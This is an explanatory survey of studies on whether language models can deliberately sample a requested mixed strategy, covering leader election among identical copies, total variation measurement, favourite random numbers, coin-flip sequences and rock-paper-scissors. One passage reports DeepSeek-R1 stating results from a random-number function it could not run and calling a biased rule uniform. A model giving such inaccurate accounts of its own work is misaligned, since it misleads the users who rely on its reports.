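# Whether language models can deliberately produce a specified mixed strategy

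## What is a mixed strategy for a language model, and why might its copies need one?

A mixed strategy is a plan that assigns a probability to each available option and leaves the choice to chance, for example "take A 30% of the time and B 70%." The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The usual example is a contest in which a predictable player loses, such as a penalty kick. If a kicker always shoots left, the goalkeeper soon learns to always dive left, so the kicker does better to mix the two sides, at rates that make diving either way equally good for the goalkeeper. A plan that always takes the same option is called a pure strategy, and it is a mixed strategy in which one of the probabilities equals 1.

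A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can receive such a plan in its instructions or work one out for itself. A single answer cannot show whether the model follows the plan, because a 30/70 plan allows both "A" and "B". Testing this requires giving the model the same prompt in many independent calls (separate runs, none of which sees the others' answers) and counting how often it gives each answer.

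### From scores to answers

A language model writes its text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula turns them into probabilities, a sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities, the token joins the text, and the next step begins. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

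P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually choose. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, A and B, and that A's logit lies 0.85 below B's. At T = 1 the sampler draws A about 30% of the time. At T = 0.5 the gap counts double and A's share falls to about 15%; at T = 2 it counts half and the share rises to about 40%. As T approaches zero the sampler takes the top-scoring token every time.

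A model's answers involve real chance unless the temperature is set to zero. But as Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, the random draw happens outside the model and picks tokens, not actions. "Move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the first draw doesn't choose between them. To follow a 30/70 plan, a model has to assign those probabilities to the tokens at the step where the two answers first differ.

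That step may come early, because current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can commit to an option long before the final token. For example, a model might write "I'll go with A" in its reasoning in 30% of runs and "I'll go with B" in the other 70%, then repeat that choice as its answer. It would follow a 30/70 plan perfectly, even though its last token is close to certain in every run.

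For this reason the quantity to look at is the outcome distribution, which Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, define as a sum over whole responses. Write P(y) for the probability of a complete response y, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and φ(y) for the option that the response ends in. The outcome distribution gives option x the probability

π(x) = Σ P(y), summed over all y with φ(y) = x

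The letter "A", the sentence "My choice is A" and four paragraphs of deliberation that end in A all count toward the probability of A. Responses with no valid option are counted separately, and their target probability is zero. A model follows its mixed strategy when π matches the target distribution, which is either the one the prompt requests or the one the model has worked out it should follow.

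Tests often compare language models before and after post-training. Developers first train a base model, which only continues text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, typically using example answers, judgments about which of two answers is better, and rewards for answers that pass some check. The first stage trains the model to match frequencies. If a phrase continues with a certain word in 30% of the training text, the best prediction gives that word a probability of 30%. The usual rewards in post-training, as Arabi and colleagues note, score each response separately, so they don't measure how often the model gives each response. Both stages change the logits, so the same prompt can have quite different outcome distributions before and after post-training.

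### Ten copies and one job

A language model may also want a mixed strategy when no opponent is trying to outguess it, because its copies may need to take different roles. A copy is another run of the same model on the same or an equivalent prompt. Copies run at the same temperature share one outcome distribution, so they cannot settle on different fixed roles. Any reasoning that leads one copy to conclude "I take the left job" leads every other copy to the same conclusion with the same probability.

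*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) traces this obstacle to Dana Angluin's 1980 proof that anonymous, identical processors cannot break their symmetry by any deterministic rule. In the smallest case, two players each pick one of two actions and score only if the actions differ. Two copies with a deterministic rule score nothing, however long they are trained. If each copy instead independently takes the first action with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half at p = 0.5.

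Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove the general version for N agents that draw independently from one distribution over K targets. Such agents can all agree for certain, by putting all the probability on one target. They can never all differ for certain. Their best chance of landing on N different targets is

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) ⋯ (1 − (N − 1)/K)

With two agents and eight targets, the chance of avoiding a collision is at most 7/8. The chance of clearing all eight targets in four rounds without a collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27, for any model, shared prompt and temperature.

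In the same work, two instances of one model had to divide coloured balls between them without communicating, and at temperature zero they completed no episodes. Labelling one instance "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not change this, since both still reasoned their way to the same salient ball. But when the prompt also told each agent to work out a division of labour from the scene and take the part that went with its label, pairs completed 99.3% of the episodes in which they had to divide targets. Labels that the copies use to divide the work are much more effective than randomizing, which is useful when the prompts contain nothing that tells the copies apart.

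Suppose, then, that ten copies receive the same message and that exactly one of them should act, say by restarting a crashed server. Zhang, Combes and Yang (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*, who give copies of one AI model started from the same prompt as an example of their general problem, describe this task under its traditional name, leader election: every participant outputs a bit, and the group succeeds when exactly one of the bits is 1. If each copy acts with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of success is

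10p(1 − p)⁹

Any of the ten copies could be the one that acts. That copy acts with probability p, and the other nine all hold back with probability (1 − p)⁹.

| Probability p that a copy acts | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.599 | 0.315 | 0.086 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.387 | 0.264 |
| 0.2 | 0.107 | 0.268 | 0.624 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best choice is p = 0.1, one divided by the number of copies, which gives a success rate of 0.387. That is far below the near-certain success that usable labels would bring, but well above zero, the rate when every copy gives the same answer. Acting at half the best probability lowers the success rate by about seven percentage points, and acting at double lowers it by about twelve, so even rough control over the probability would be useful.

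However, each copy has to make its own random draw. If all ten copies read the same random number and act when it is below 0.1, each copy acts 10% of the time, as it should, but the group never succeeds because either all ten act or none does. Zhang and colleagues state more generally that shared randomness does not break the symmetry but private randomness can, though two participants may still draw the same thing.

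Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) show in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that a copy that thought the matter through would have no reason to depart from p = 0.1. They study teams whose members all receive the same payoff and use the same strategy, and they expect such teams to become common partly because many artificial agents will run the same code. In their opening example, two identical self-driving taxis can serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if both serve the same group. The best shared strategy is for each taxi to toss a fair coin, which gives an average payoff of 1.5.

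Their theorem is that any shared strategy that small shared changes cannot improve is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no single member can gain by switching alone. To see why, suppose one member could gain by switching to some action, and every member shifts a little probability to that action. If the shift is small enough, it is much more likely to change exactly one member's move than to change two or more. Changing exactly one is a gain by assumption, so the small shared change would improve the strategy, which contradicts the premise. In the ten-copy case, when the other nine copies each act with probability 0.1, a copy has the same chance of success whether it acts or holds back. If it acts, success requires that none of the other nine does, which has probability 0.9⁹ = 0.387. If it holds back, success requires that exactly one of the nine acts, which has probability 9 × 0.1 × 0.9⁸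 = 0.387.

A team of copies sometimes does best without randomizing. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that earn 1 if all choose action a, and slightly more, 1 + ε, if exactly one chooses b while the other nine choose c. If someone can assign the roles, the second arrangement is better. Without assigned roles, attempting it is the ten-copy problem again, worth at most 0.387 × (1 + ε) on average, so the robots should all choose a. Emmons and colleagues also generated games with random payoffs, and the best shared strategy was mixed in 36% to 60% of them, depending on the number of players and actions, but it was never mixed in games that pay most when everyone does the same thing.

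### Four abilities, and the word "deliberately"

To arrive at a mixed strategy unprompted and carry it out, a model must recognize that the problem calls for randomizing, find the right probabilities, state them, and act at those rates. Experiments differ in how many of these abilities they require. The instruction "choose A with probability 30%" requires only the last. By contrast, Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, used a horse-racing game in which uniformly random play is an equilibrium. The software offered the model a randomly drawn horse in every round, so the model only had to decide whether to use it, and a failure could not come from an inability to produce random choices.

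Some current models can calculate how often they should make a choice but fail to make it at that rate. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, tested Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6.2 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in November 2026. In one test, the prompt told the model to act as a tiny magnet with two possible states, at a given temperature, under a physical rule that fixes how often it should take each state. All four models returned the more probable state every time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, whose reasoning Wang could read, had calculated the correct probability first. One reply included the explanation "I have no random number generator here".

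A second test shows the opposite pattern. The model held one of three roles, its goal was for no team member to share a role with a neighbour, and it could use a tool that rolled a die with whatever weights the model chose. In the position that Wang examined most closely, the model had one conflict with a neighbour and any change of role would cost at least one more. Claude Opus 5.5 used a weighted roll to leave that position in 21 of 96 calls. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in none of 496. In a separate set of calls Wang asked Claude Opus 5.5 for its reason, and all ten replies that left the position contained the argument from symmetry: the neighbour in the same role sees the same situation, so if both stay put the conflict remains. Here the model recognised a need for chance and chose the weights, while the tool supplied the ability to act on them. (In Wang's simulation neighbours never in fact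 moved at the same moment, so the argument fitted the prompt better than it fitted the simulation.)

Here, "deliberately" means that the model controls its frequencies so that they follow the requested probabilities; it need not imply anything about the model's inner life. A model that picks A in 30% of calls whatever the request will match a request for 30% by luck, but it will miss a request for 60%. The frequencies must also change by the right amount. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for A with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, and got A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the two probabilities, the model's single answer changed to B. The model clearly responded to the request, but the frequency of A fell from 100% to 0% when it should have fallen from 70% to 30%. This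 kind of collapse, in which nearly every call returns the same option, is common enough that a test with only one target can easily mislead.

The prompt should also stay fixed within a test. In many of Wang's tests, a program reshuffled the options' letters before every call. This sensibly keeps a bias toward the letter A from distorting the results, but it also makes a model that always answers "A" look like a fair coin, because the shuffling supplies the randomness. Copies of that model sharing one unshuffled prompt would all choose the same option.

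### Measuring the miss

The standard measure of the distance between two distributions p and q is the total variation distance, or TV:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, summed over all options x

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no option in common. With two options, A and B, it is the difference between the two distributions' probabilities of A. If the target is 30% A and 70% B, a model that always answers B has a TV of 0.3 from the target, and one that always answers A has a TV of 0.7.

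A model can have a low TV without randomising at all. Arabi and colleagues include a target coin that should land heads once in 200 tosses, and a model that always answered "tails" would score a TV of only 0.005 on it. In the example of the ten copies, where the best plan is p = 0.1, a model that never acts and a model that acts 20% of the time both have a TV of 0.1, but the group never succeeds with the first and succeeds 27% of the time with the second. It is therefore useful to look at the frequencies themselves as well as the TV.

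Sampling noise also affects the measured TV, because a test that counts answers uses only a finite number of draws from the outcome distribution. Even a perfect sampler, one that draws exactly from the target, will seldom return exactly 30 A's in 100 calls at p = 0.3. The standard error, the typical size of the miss, is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points, and the average TV over many such tests is about 0.037. With 500 calls, the average falls to about 0.016. It rises with more options, so with ten equally likely options and 100 calls, a perfect sampler's average TV is about 0.12, which would look like a clear failure on a coin flip.

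Raw TV values from tests with different numbers of calls or options are therefore not comparable. Arabi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average TV of a perfect sampler with the same number of draws, and they call the result excess TV. A model with a TV of 0.05 after 100 calls at p = 0.3 has an excess TV of about 0.013, so its TV is close to what chance alone would produce. A TV of 0.30 in the same test gives an excess of about 0.26. A perfect sampler's excess TV averages zero, so it will be slightly negative in some tests.

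A tester can avoid the noise altogether when the answer is a single token and the model writes no reasoning first, because the logits then give the outcome probabilities directly. This doesn't work when the model reasons first because, as Gu and colleagues observe, the final logits give the probabilities only for that particular piece of reasoning. The tester would have to average over all the reasoning the model might have written, which in practice means going back to counting answers.

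Many experiments report a goodness-of-fit test with or instead of a distance. The test yields a p-value, the probability that a perfect sampler would miss the target by at least as much as the model did. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a failure. For 100 calls at a target of 30%, any count of A's from 22 to 38 passes the common chi-square test.

A pass in such a test is weak evidence, since a model whose true rate was 35% instead of 30% would pass about three times in four. A failure doesn't always mean that the error is large enough to matter. With 10,000 calls, a model whose true rate was 31% would fail more often than not, although 31% is as good as 30% for nearly any purpose. The p-value depends on both the size of the error and the number of calls, so measuring the size requires TV or the frequencies themselves.

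The ten copies need to choose independently just as much as they need the right rate, and testing for independence requires looking at groups of answers, not just a tally of single ones. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, ran groups of four agents, built on GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash, and counted how many agents in each group chose to take part. They compared the share of unanimous groups with the share that independent agents would produce at the same overall rate. If four agents each take part independently with probability 1/3, all four make the same choice with probability 17/81, or about 21%. A much higher share of unanimous groups would suggest that something in the agents' common input settles the choice for all of them.

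## What do models do when asked to pick at random?

A request such as "give me a random number between 1 and 10" states no probabilities, but it implies that every option should be equally likely. The model doesn't have to work out the probabilities, so this is the simplest test of whether it can carry out a mixed strategy. In an early study, *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) asked ChatGPT-4 and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. They collected 510 numbers from ChatGPT-4 and 200 from Codex, and neither set was close to even.

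Renda and colleagues also compared independent calls with batch generation, in which the model writes many draws in a single response, so earlier draws can influence later ones. They used LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta released in 2023. The prompt held up to ten example numbers, and the model had to supply the next. The largest LLaMA models came fairly close to an even spread in independent calls when the prompt held many examples. Batch generation generally did worse, and so did Alpaca, a LLaMA model further trained on instructions.

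### Favourite answers

The assistants that followed are far more capable, but many of them repeatedly give the same answer. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, for uniform random picks in five formats, with 200 independent calls for each. It chose 42 in 78% of picks from 1 to 100 and 7 in 97% of picks from 1 to 10. It chose heads in 85% of coin flips and the letter G in 47% of picks from the alphabet. Its decimals between 0 and 1 all fell between 0.27 and 0.76.

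When the prompt ruled out GPT-4o's favourite answer, the model mostly switched to a new favourite. It picked 37 in 52% of calls when the prompt ruled out 42, and 3 in 71% when the prompt ruled out 7. It never gave a forbidden answer. The new preference was weaker for letters, where ruling out G made K the most common answer, but in only 16% of calls.

Jang and colleagues then put the 1-to-100 request to five newer models, of which GPT-5.4 is the most recent.

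| Model | Favourite number | Share of calls | Different numbers in 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Perfect sampler, on average | none | about 3% | about 87 |

These shares limit how often two copies of a model can differ. Two copies pick the same number with probability Σ p(x)². This is 1% for a perfect sampler, at least 60% for GPT-4o, because both copies will often say 42, and close to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.4 it is at most about 11%, because the sum is never larger than the biggest single share. Two copies of GPT-5.4 would therefore pick different numbers at least about 89% of the time, even though it is still a biased sampler.

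Later models do not all share this improvement. For *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six models for six numbers from 1 to 49, 200 times each, on 1 September 2026: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Mistral Large, Claude Sonnet 5, Perplexity's Sonar and Gemini 3.7 Flash. There are 13,983,816 possible tickets, so a perfect sampler has about one chance in 700 of repeating any ticket in 200 draws. Each model's most common ticket made up between 22.5% (Grok 4.5) and 68% (Sonar) of its answers. GPT-5.6 Luna produced only eight different tickets, and half of its answers were 7, 14, 22, 31, 38, 46. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.5 had the same most common ticket.

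Żatuchin used the providers' default settings and could not rule out that some providers stored answers and reused them when a prompt was repeated, which would exaggerate the repetition. Stored answers cannot explain the results in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026). Ansari ran small downloadable models, such as Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and computed their answer probabilities directly instead of counting answers. Ansari multiplied the probabilities of the tokens that spell each number, then multiplied by the probability that the model stops there. Without that last factor, the "1" that begins "17" would count as an answer of 1. Across 33 combinations of instruction-tuned model and prompt format, 7 was the most likely pick from 1 to 10 in 28, and 3 was the most likely pick from 1 to 5 in 30. No number from 1 to 100 was favoured as consistently, though 42 was the most likely pick more often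 than any other number.

Ansari's method also separates the model's effect from the sampler's. Many services discard the least likely tokens before each draw, which could cause the concentration. At a typical setting, this added only 0.035 to the median TV from uniform, so most of the concentration was already in the models' own probabilities. The equivalent base models were closer to uniform in all 15 pairs that Ansari could compare, which suggests that post-training contributes to the concentration.

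### How human are the favourites?

People also have favourite numbers. Ansari compares the models' answers with those from a study by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Across this study and three earlier ones, 28% of the 1,770 answers were 7. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous, and that the even digits, the multiples of 3, the ends of the range and the midpoint all seem too obvious, which leaves 7.

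The models' choices partly fit Kubovy and Psotka's account. Ansari's instruction-tuned models almost never chose the lowest or highest number in the range, and most of them favored odd numbers when picking from 1 to 100. But they did not generally avoid the midpoint, and they almost never chose multiples of 10, which the account does not predict. People may also avoid multiples of 10 when the range is wide. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) cites an informal online survey of 200,000 people in which multiples of 10 were the least popular picks from 1 to 100. DeepSeek V3.2 differed from both the other models and people in preferring 1.

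The larger difference is how strongly people and GPT-4o favor 7. About 28% of people choose it, while GPT-4o outputs it in 97% of calls. The human figure combines people with different habits and moods, while copies of a model all have the same tendencies. A group of people would therefore spread their choices over the options much better than a group of copies would, even if no individual person were good at choosing at random.

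### What changes the favourite

In an experiment from early 2025, Coronado-Blázquez tested how much a model's favourite number depends on the request. The experiment covered GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. It called each model 100 times for every combination of seven languages, three ranges and six temperatures, making 75,600 calls in all. The models usually favoured 3 or 4 when picking from 1 to 5, 7 from 1 to 10, and 37, 42, 47 or 73 from 1 to 100. In the 1 to 5 range, every combination of model, language and temperature failed a test of uniformity by a huge margin.

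The prompt's language often changed how strongly a model favoured a number, and sometimes which number it favoured. Asked for a number from 1 to 10 at temperature 2, Gemini 2.0 picked 7 in every English call, but in 54% of Spanish calls and 34% of Japanese ones. Llama 3.1 favoured 8 when the prompt was in Chinese or Russian, and DeepSeek-R1 favoured 5 in Chinese.

Raising the temperature did not reliably make answers more varied. In Chinese, GPT-4o-mini gave only one answer at temperature 0.1 and six different answers at temperature 2, but Mistral 7B's answers hardly changed. A higher temperature can have little effect when a model strongly favours one answer. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 0.9999 at temperature 1, doubling the temperature halves the gap between their logits, but that option still has a probability of 0.99. High temperatures also make unrelated tokens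 more likely, and at temperature 2 between 10% and 15% of GPT-4o-mini's replies contained nonsense.

DeepSeek-R1 was the only one of the six models that wrote out its reasoning before answering, sometimes for several minutes. In more than 60% of calls it proposed a Python random-number function, which it could not run, and in many of these it reported a result anyway. It also considered using imaginary dice, the current time and the digits of pi. In one call it turned seven invented coin flips into a number from 1 to 100 by a rule that gave the numbers from 72 to 99 two chances each and the rest only one, though it wrote that the rule treated every number alike. In about 60% of calls it eventually concluded in its reasoning that it was overcomplicating the task and simply named a number, often mentioning well-known choices such as 42 or 73. Its answers were among the most varied of the six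 models' but still far from uniform.

Newer models are sensitive to language as well. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark of 200 choices between equivalent options, some in text and some in pictures. The researchers ran each choice 50 times on seven models at temperature 1, with reasoning switched off. They use "stochastic collapse" to describe answers that concentrate on a few options despite an instruction to choose randomly.

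On a coin flip, GPT 5.1 gave heads in 84% of English calls and 54% of Chinese ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly heads in French. Asked for an integer from −10 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned the same number in all 50 calls, in both English and Chinese. Kimi K2.5 spread its answers fairly widely in English but gave a single number in Chinese. The near-even results are less certain than those where a model almost always gave the same answer, because 50 flips leave a standard error of seven percentage points. A result of 54% heads is consistent with a fair coin, but also with one that lands heads 60% of the time.

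Four-digit PINs gave the most encouraging result. Zheng and colleagues score randomness by entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread, divided by the highest possible entropy, so 0 means a single answer and 1 means an even spread. Most models scored above 0.87, and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.99, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 0.27 and kept repeating one PIN. However, 50 answers cannot show an even spread over 10,000 PINs. Even if all 50 were different, their stated formula would give at most 0.42, so the published scores must use a different maximum, perhaps the one for 50 answers. The high scores do suggest that few PINs came up twice, but a model that drew evenly from only 1,000 PINs would also produce just one or two matching pairs in 50 calls. That would often be good enough for copies of a model that only need to get different PINs.

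Zheng and colleagues also report that the models with higher user ratings collapsed more. The evidence is weak because it covers only seven models, all without reasoning, and GPT-5.4's wide spread in the test by Jang and colleagues suggests the opposite.

Small details of the prompt can matter as much as its language. Żatuchin used four wordings, and Grok 4.5's most common ticket made up 8% of answers under one of them but 72% under "Pick six lottery numbers between 1 and 49", the only wording without the word "random". In *Prompting Luck*, Bergqvist, Nørgaard and Nelander (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model, supply the numbers for a simulated slot machine. In one version of the game, 10s made up 15.9% of the numbers when the prompt mentioned 10 as a lucky number, compared with an average of 1.7% in comparable prompts that did not. Mentioning ten o'clock had no such effect.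 In one of the picture tests by Zheng and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to choose among four copies of the same picture of a rose, one of them blurred too slightly for people to notice. It chose the blurred copy in 44 of 50 English calls and all 50 Chinese ones.

This variation doesn't help copies that share a prompt, because switching from English to Japanese or including a lucky number in the instructions changes the probabilities for all of them in the same way.

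### Sequences of coin flips

Much of the research on human randomness uses sequences instead of single picks. When people invent a series of coin flips, they switch between heads and tails too often, avoid long runs of one side, and usually start with heads. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) gave this task to the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

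The first test asked models for a single flip of "a fair coin". At temperature 1, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 always gave heads, and Qwen 2.5 gave heads least often, at 81%. People start with heads about 80% of the time. This rises to 87% when the instructions mention heads first and falls to 67% when they mention tails first. Word order had no consistent effect across the models. Qwen showed the opposite pattern to people, giving heads 47% of the time when the prompt mentioned heads first and 91% when it mentioned tails first.

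Van Koevering and Kleinberg then asked for 20 flips in one response. Over 94% of the sequences began with heads. Most of the models switched sides on roughly 70% of flips, even at high temperatures, compared with 50% for a fair coin and about 60% for people. All the models almost entirely avoided three heads in a row, which a fair coin produces in one of every eight groups of three flips. GPT-4 was especially rigid. After a first flip of heads, its logits implied a probability of about 0.001 for a second head. GPT-3.5 was less rigid and sometimes wrote long runs.

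These habits make the sequences predictable. Van Koevering and Kleinberg fitted a simple statistical model to guess each flip from the seven before it. The lowest possible average squared error is 0.25 for a fair coin, and the best result for human sequences is just above 0.24. Most of the language models' sequences gave lower errors, so they were easier to predict than people's.

The models were probably not copying sequences from their training text. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found almost no coin-flip sequences in samples of common training data, and when they gave models the start of an earlier sequence, the continuations matched the original no better than chance. Format also affected the results. Llama 3 8B switched sides too often, on 65% of flips, when the letters were separated by spaces, but too seldom, on 38%, when they were not. *FLIPS* (2026) uses such habits to identify models,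 building a fingerprint from the random-looking sequences they write, and notes that people can be identified in a similar way.

### A random-looking list and a random draw

A sequence of coin flips can look random even if every copy of a model writes the same one. Llama 3 began 97% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads. A fair coin produces that opening as often as any other four flips, so it wouldn't look suspicious in a single response. But if ten copies each used their third flip to decide whether to act, nearly all of them would get heads.

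When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 20 draws in one response, the proportions in the list almost matched the target, with a TV of at most 0.05 on each of five tasks. They repeated each request ten times and compared the order of the items. The correlation between the lists was at least 0.96, where 1 means the same order every time, so GPT-4o was in effect writing the same well-balanced list each time. If many copies each wrote such a list and used the seventh item, nearly all of them would get the same item.

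Conversely, a model's sequences can look artificial even though its choices are random across runs. A model might always alternate between heads and tails, but start with heads in half of its runs and tails in the other half. Anyone who sees the first flip can predict the rest of that sequence, but across runs, each flip is heads half the time. Copies of the model that each used one flip from their own sequence would choose independently and at the right rate.

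Excessive switching is therefore a problem mainly when an opponent can see a player's earlier moves. For copies that each make one choice, success depends on how often a given flip comes up heads across independent calls. If two copies must choose different actions and each uses the first flip of a sequence, they succeed half the time with a fair coin. At temperature 1, GPT-4 started with heads in 89% of sequences and Llama 3 in all of them, so two copies of GPT-4 would succeed about 20% of the time and two copies of Llama 3 would never succeed.

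## How do models act in games and tasks where the right answer is to randomise?

In rock-paper-scissors, the player has to work out from the rules that it should randomise, whereas a model asked for a random number is told to. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, so every fixed move loses to another. No pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium, because at least one player could do better by switching.

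The only equilibrium is a mixed one. Score a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and let r, p and s be the probabilities with which a player chooses rock, paper and scissors. An opponent who makes the same move every time gains, on average per round,

- r − s by always playing paper
- p − r by always playing scissors
- s − p by always playing rock

These three gains add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent can profit by repeating the corresponding move. They are all zero only when r, p and s each equal one-third. For example, a player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20% loses on average 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per round to an opponent who always plays paper.

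A player's exploitability is the most that an opponent can gain in this way. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) defines it for zero-sum games in general, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so that a pair of strategies has zero exploitability only if it is a Nash equilibrium. Strategies with the same TV from uniform can differ in exploitability. Mixing the three moves at 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and mixing them at 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 both give a TV of 1/6, but the first mix loses up to 0.25 per round and the second up to 0.33.

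### Rock-paper-scissors

Alonso Silva reported in 2024 that language models could state the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors but did not play it. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested this on 20 models in *The Illusion of Randomness*. They prompted each model in 100 independent calls at temperature 1 to reason about the Nash equilibrium and then choose one move. Every model stated that each move should have a probability of one-third. Their total variation distance (TV) from that target ranged from 0.107 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.667 for Qwen 2.5 Max, which is the highest possible value, so Qwen must have made the same move every time. A perfect sampler would average about 0.056 over 100 calls. GPT-4 Turbo's result is therefore only slightly worse than chance could explain, while those of o3-mini (0.647) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.637) are much worse.

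Larger and newer models did not do better. Averaged over several versions of the prompt, the smallest Llama 3 model (8 billion parameters) had a TV of 0.167, and the largest (405 billion) had a TV of 0.472. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 were further from uniform than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.

The versions differed only in the order of the three moves, but the order had a large effect. Guo and colleagues called GPT-4o 1,000 times with each order. The last column below gives r − s, calculated from their counts.

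| Order in the prompt | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Opponent's gain per round from always playing paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 43.2% | 39.4% | 17.4% | 0.26 |
| Rock, scissors, paper | 48.2% | 34.4% | 17.4% | 0.31 |
| Paper, scissors, rock | 71.8% | 9.2% | 19.0% | 0.53 |
| Paper, rock, scissors | 75.2% | 10.0% | 14.8% | 0.60 |
| Scissors, paper, rock | 66.4% | 30.5% | 3.1% | 0.63 |
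| Scissors, rock, paper | 91.7% | 7.4% | 0.9% | 0.91 |

Paper is the best reply to GPT-4o in every row, but it earns more than three times as much in the last row as in the first. Eleven of the 20 models favoured rock whichever of the six possible orders the moves were listed in. Other models' choices depended on the order. Qwen 2.5 Max usually took the middle option, and GPT-4.5 tended to choose whatever beats the first move listed, apparently treating that move as the opponent's likely choice.

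Irrelevant text in the prompt also changed how often models chose each move. When Guo and colleagues added a passage about a man skipping rocks across a lake, the models chose rock more often, and similar passages increased their use of paper and scissors. Most models played more rock when the prompt cast them as a man and more paper when it cast them as a woman, although they also wrote that gender made no difference to the equilibrium. An opponent who can add a sentence to the prompt may therefore be able to exploit the model without studying its past moves.

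Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, had copies of GPT-4o mini play each other in 100 separate one-round games of rock-paper-scissors under each of seven prompts. The prompts allowed only a one-letter answer, so the model had no room to reason. On average it chose rock 77% of the time, paper 12% and scissors 11%, so an opponent who always played paper would gain a net 0.66 wins per round. Asking for randomness made the bias worse. Adding the word "Randomly" to one prompt raised the share of rock from 75% to 90%, and with a further sentence explaining that the best strategy is to randomise, the share was 87%.

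The copies also tied in 64% of the games, whereas uniform play would produce ties in a third of them. In a longer test, two copies played 1,000 rounds and saw the full record each time. Under one prompt, ties rose from 72% in the first 100 rounds to 81% in the rest. The copies' preference for rock accounts for nearly all of these ties. Over the whole match they played rock 87% of the time and paper 12%, and two independent players with those frequencies would tie in 77% of rounds. Vidler and Walsh suggest that the copies may have been avoiding losses, but tying instead of losing would have gained them nothing, because under that prompt both scored zero.

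In standard rock-paper-scissors, a model would aim for equal thirds if it solved the game, but also if it simply assumed that "random" means "even". In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) separated these two possibilities by using unequal payoffs. When rock beat scissors, the winner got 4 points and the loser 0. Other wins gave the winner 3 points and the loser 1, and ties gave each player 2. Compared with a tie, the winner therefore gains 2 points and the loser loses 2 when rock meets scissors, and 1 point each way in any other win. Suppose the model plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Relative to a tie, an opponent who always plays rock gains an average of 2s − p per round, one who always plays paper gains r − s, and one who always plays scissors gains p − 2r. All three are zero only at the equilibrium, where r = 1/4, p = 1/2 and s = 1/4.

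Six models, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, played 50-round matches against one another and against themselves in a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs for the three moves. They chose the moves about equally often, as people had in an earlier experiment. An opponent who always played rock could gain a third of a point per round against this even play. But the published prompt ranks wins above ties and ties above losses without giving the payoffs, so the models could learn the values only from the scores after each round. Their even play is therefore weak evidence that they could not find the equilibrium.

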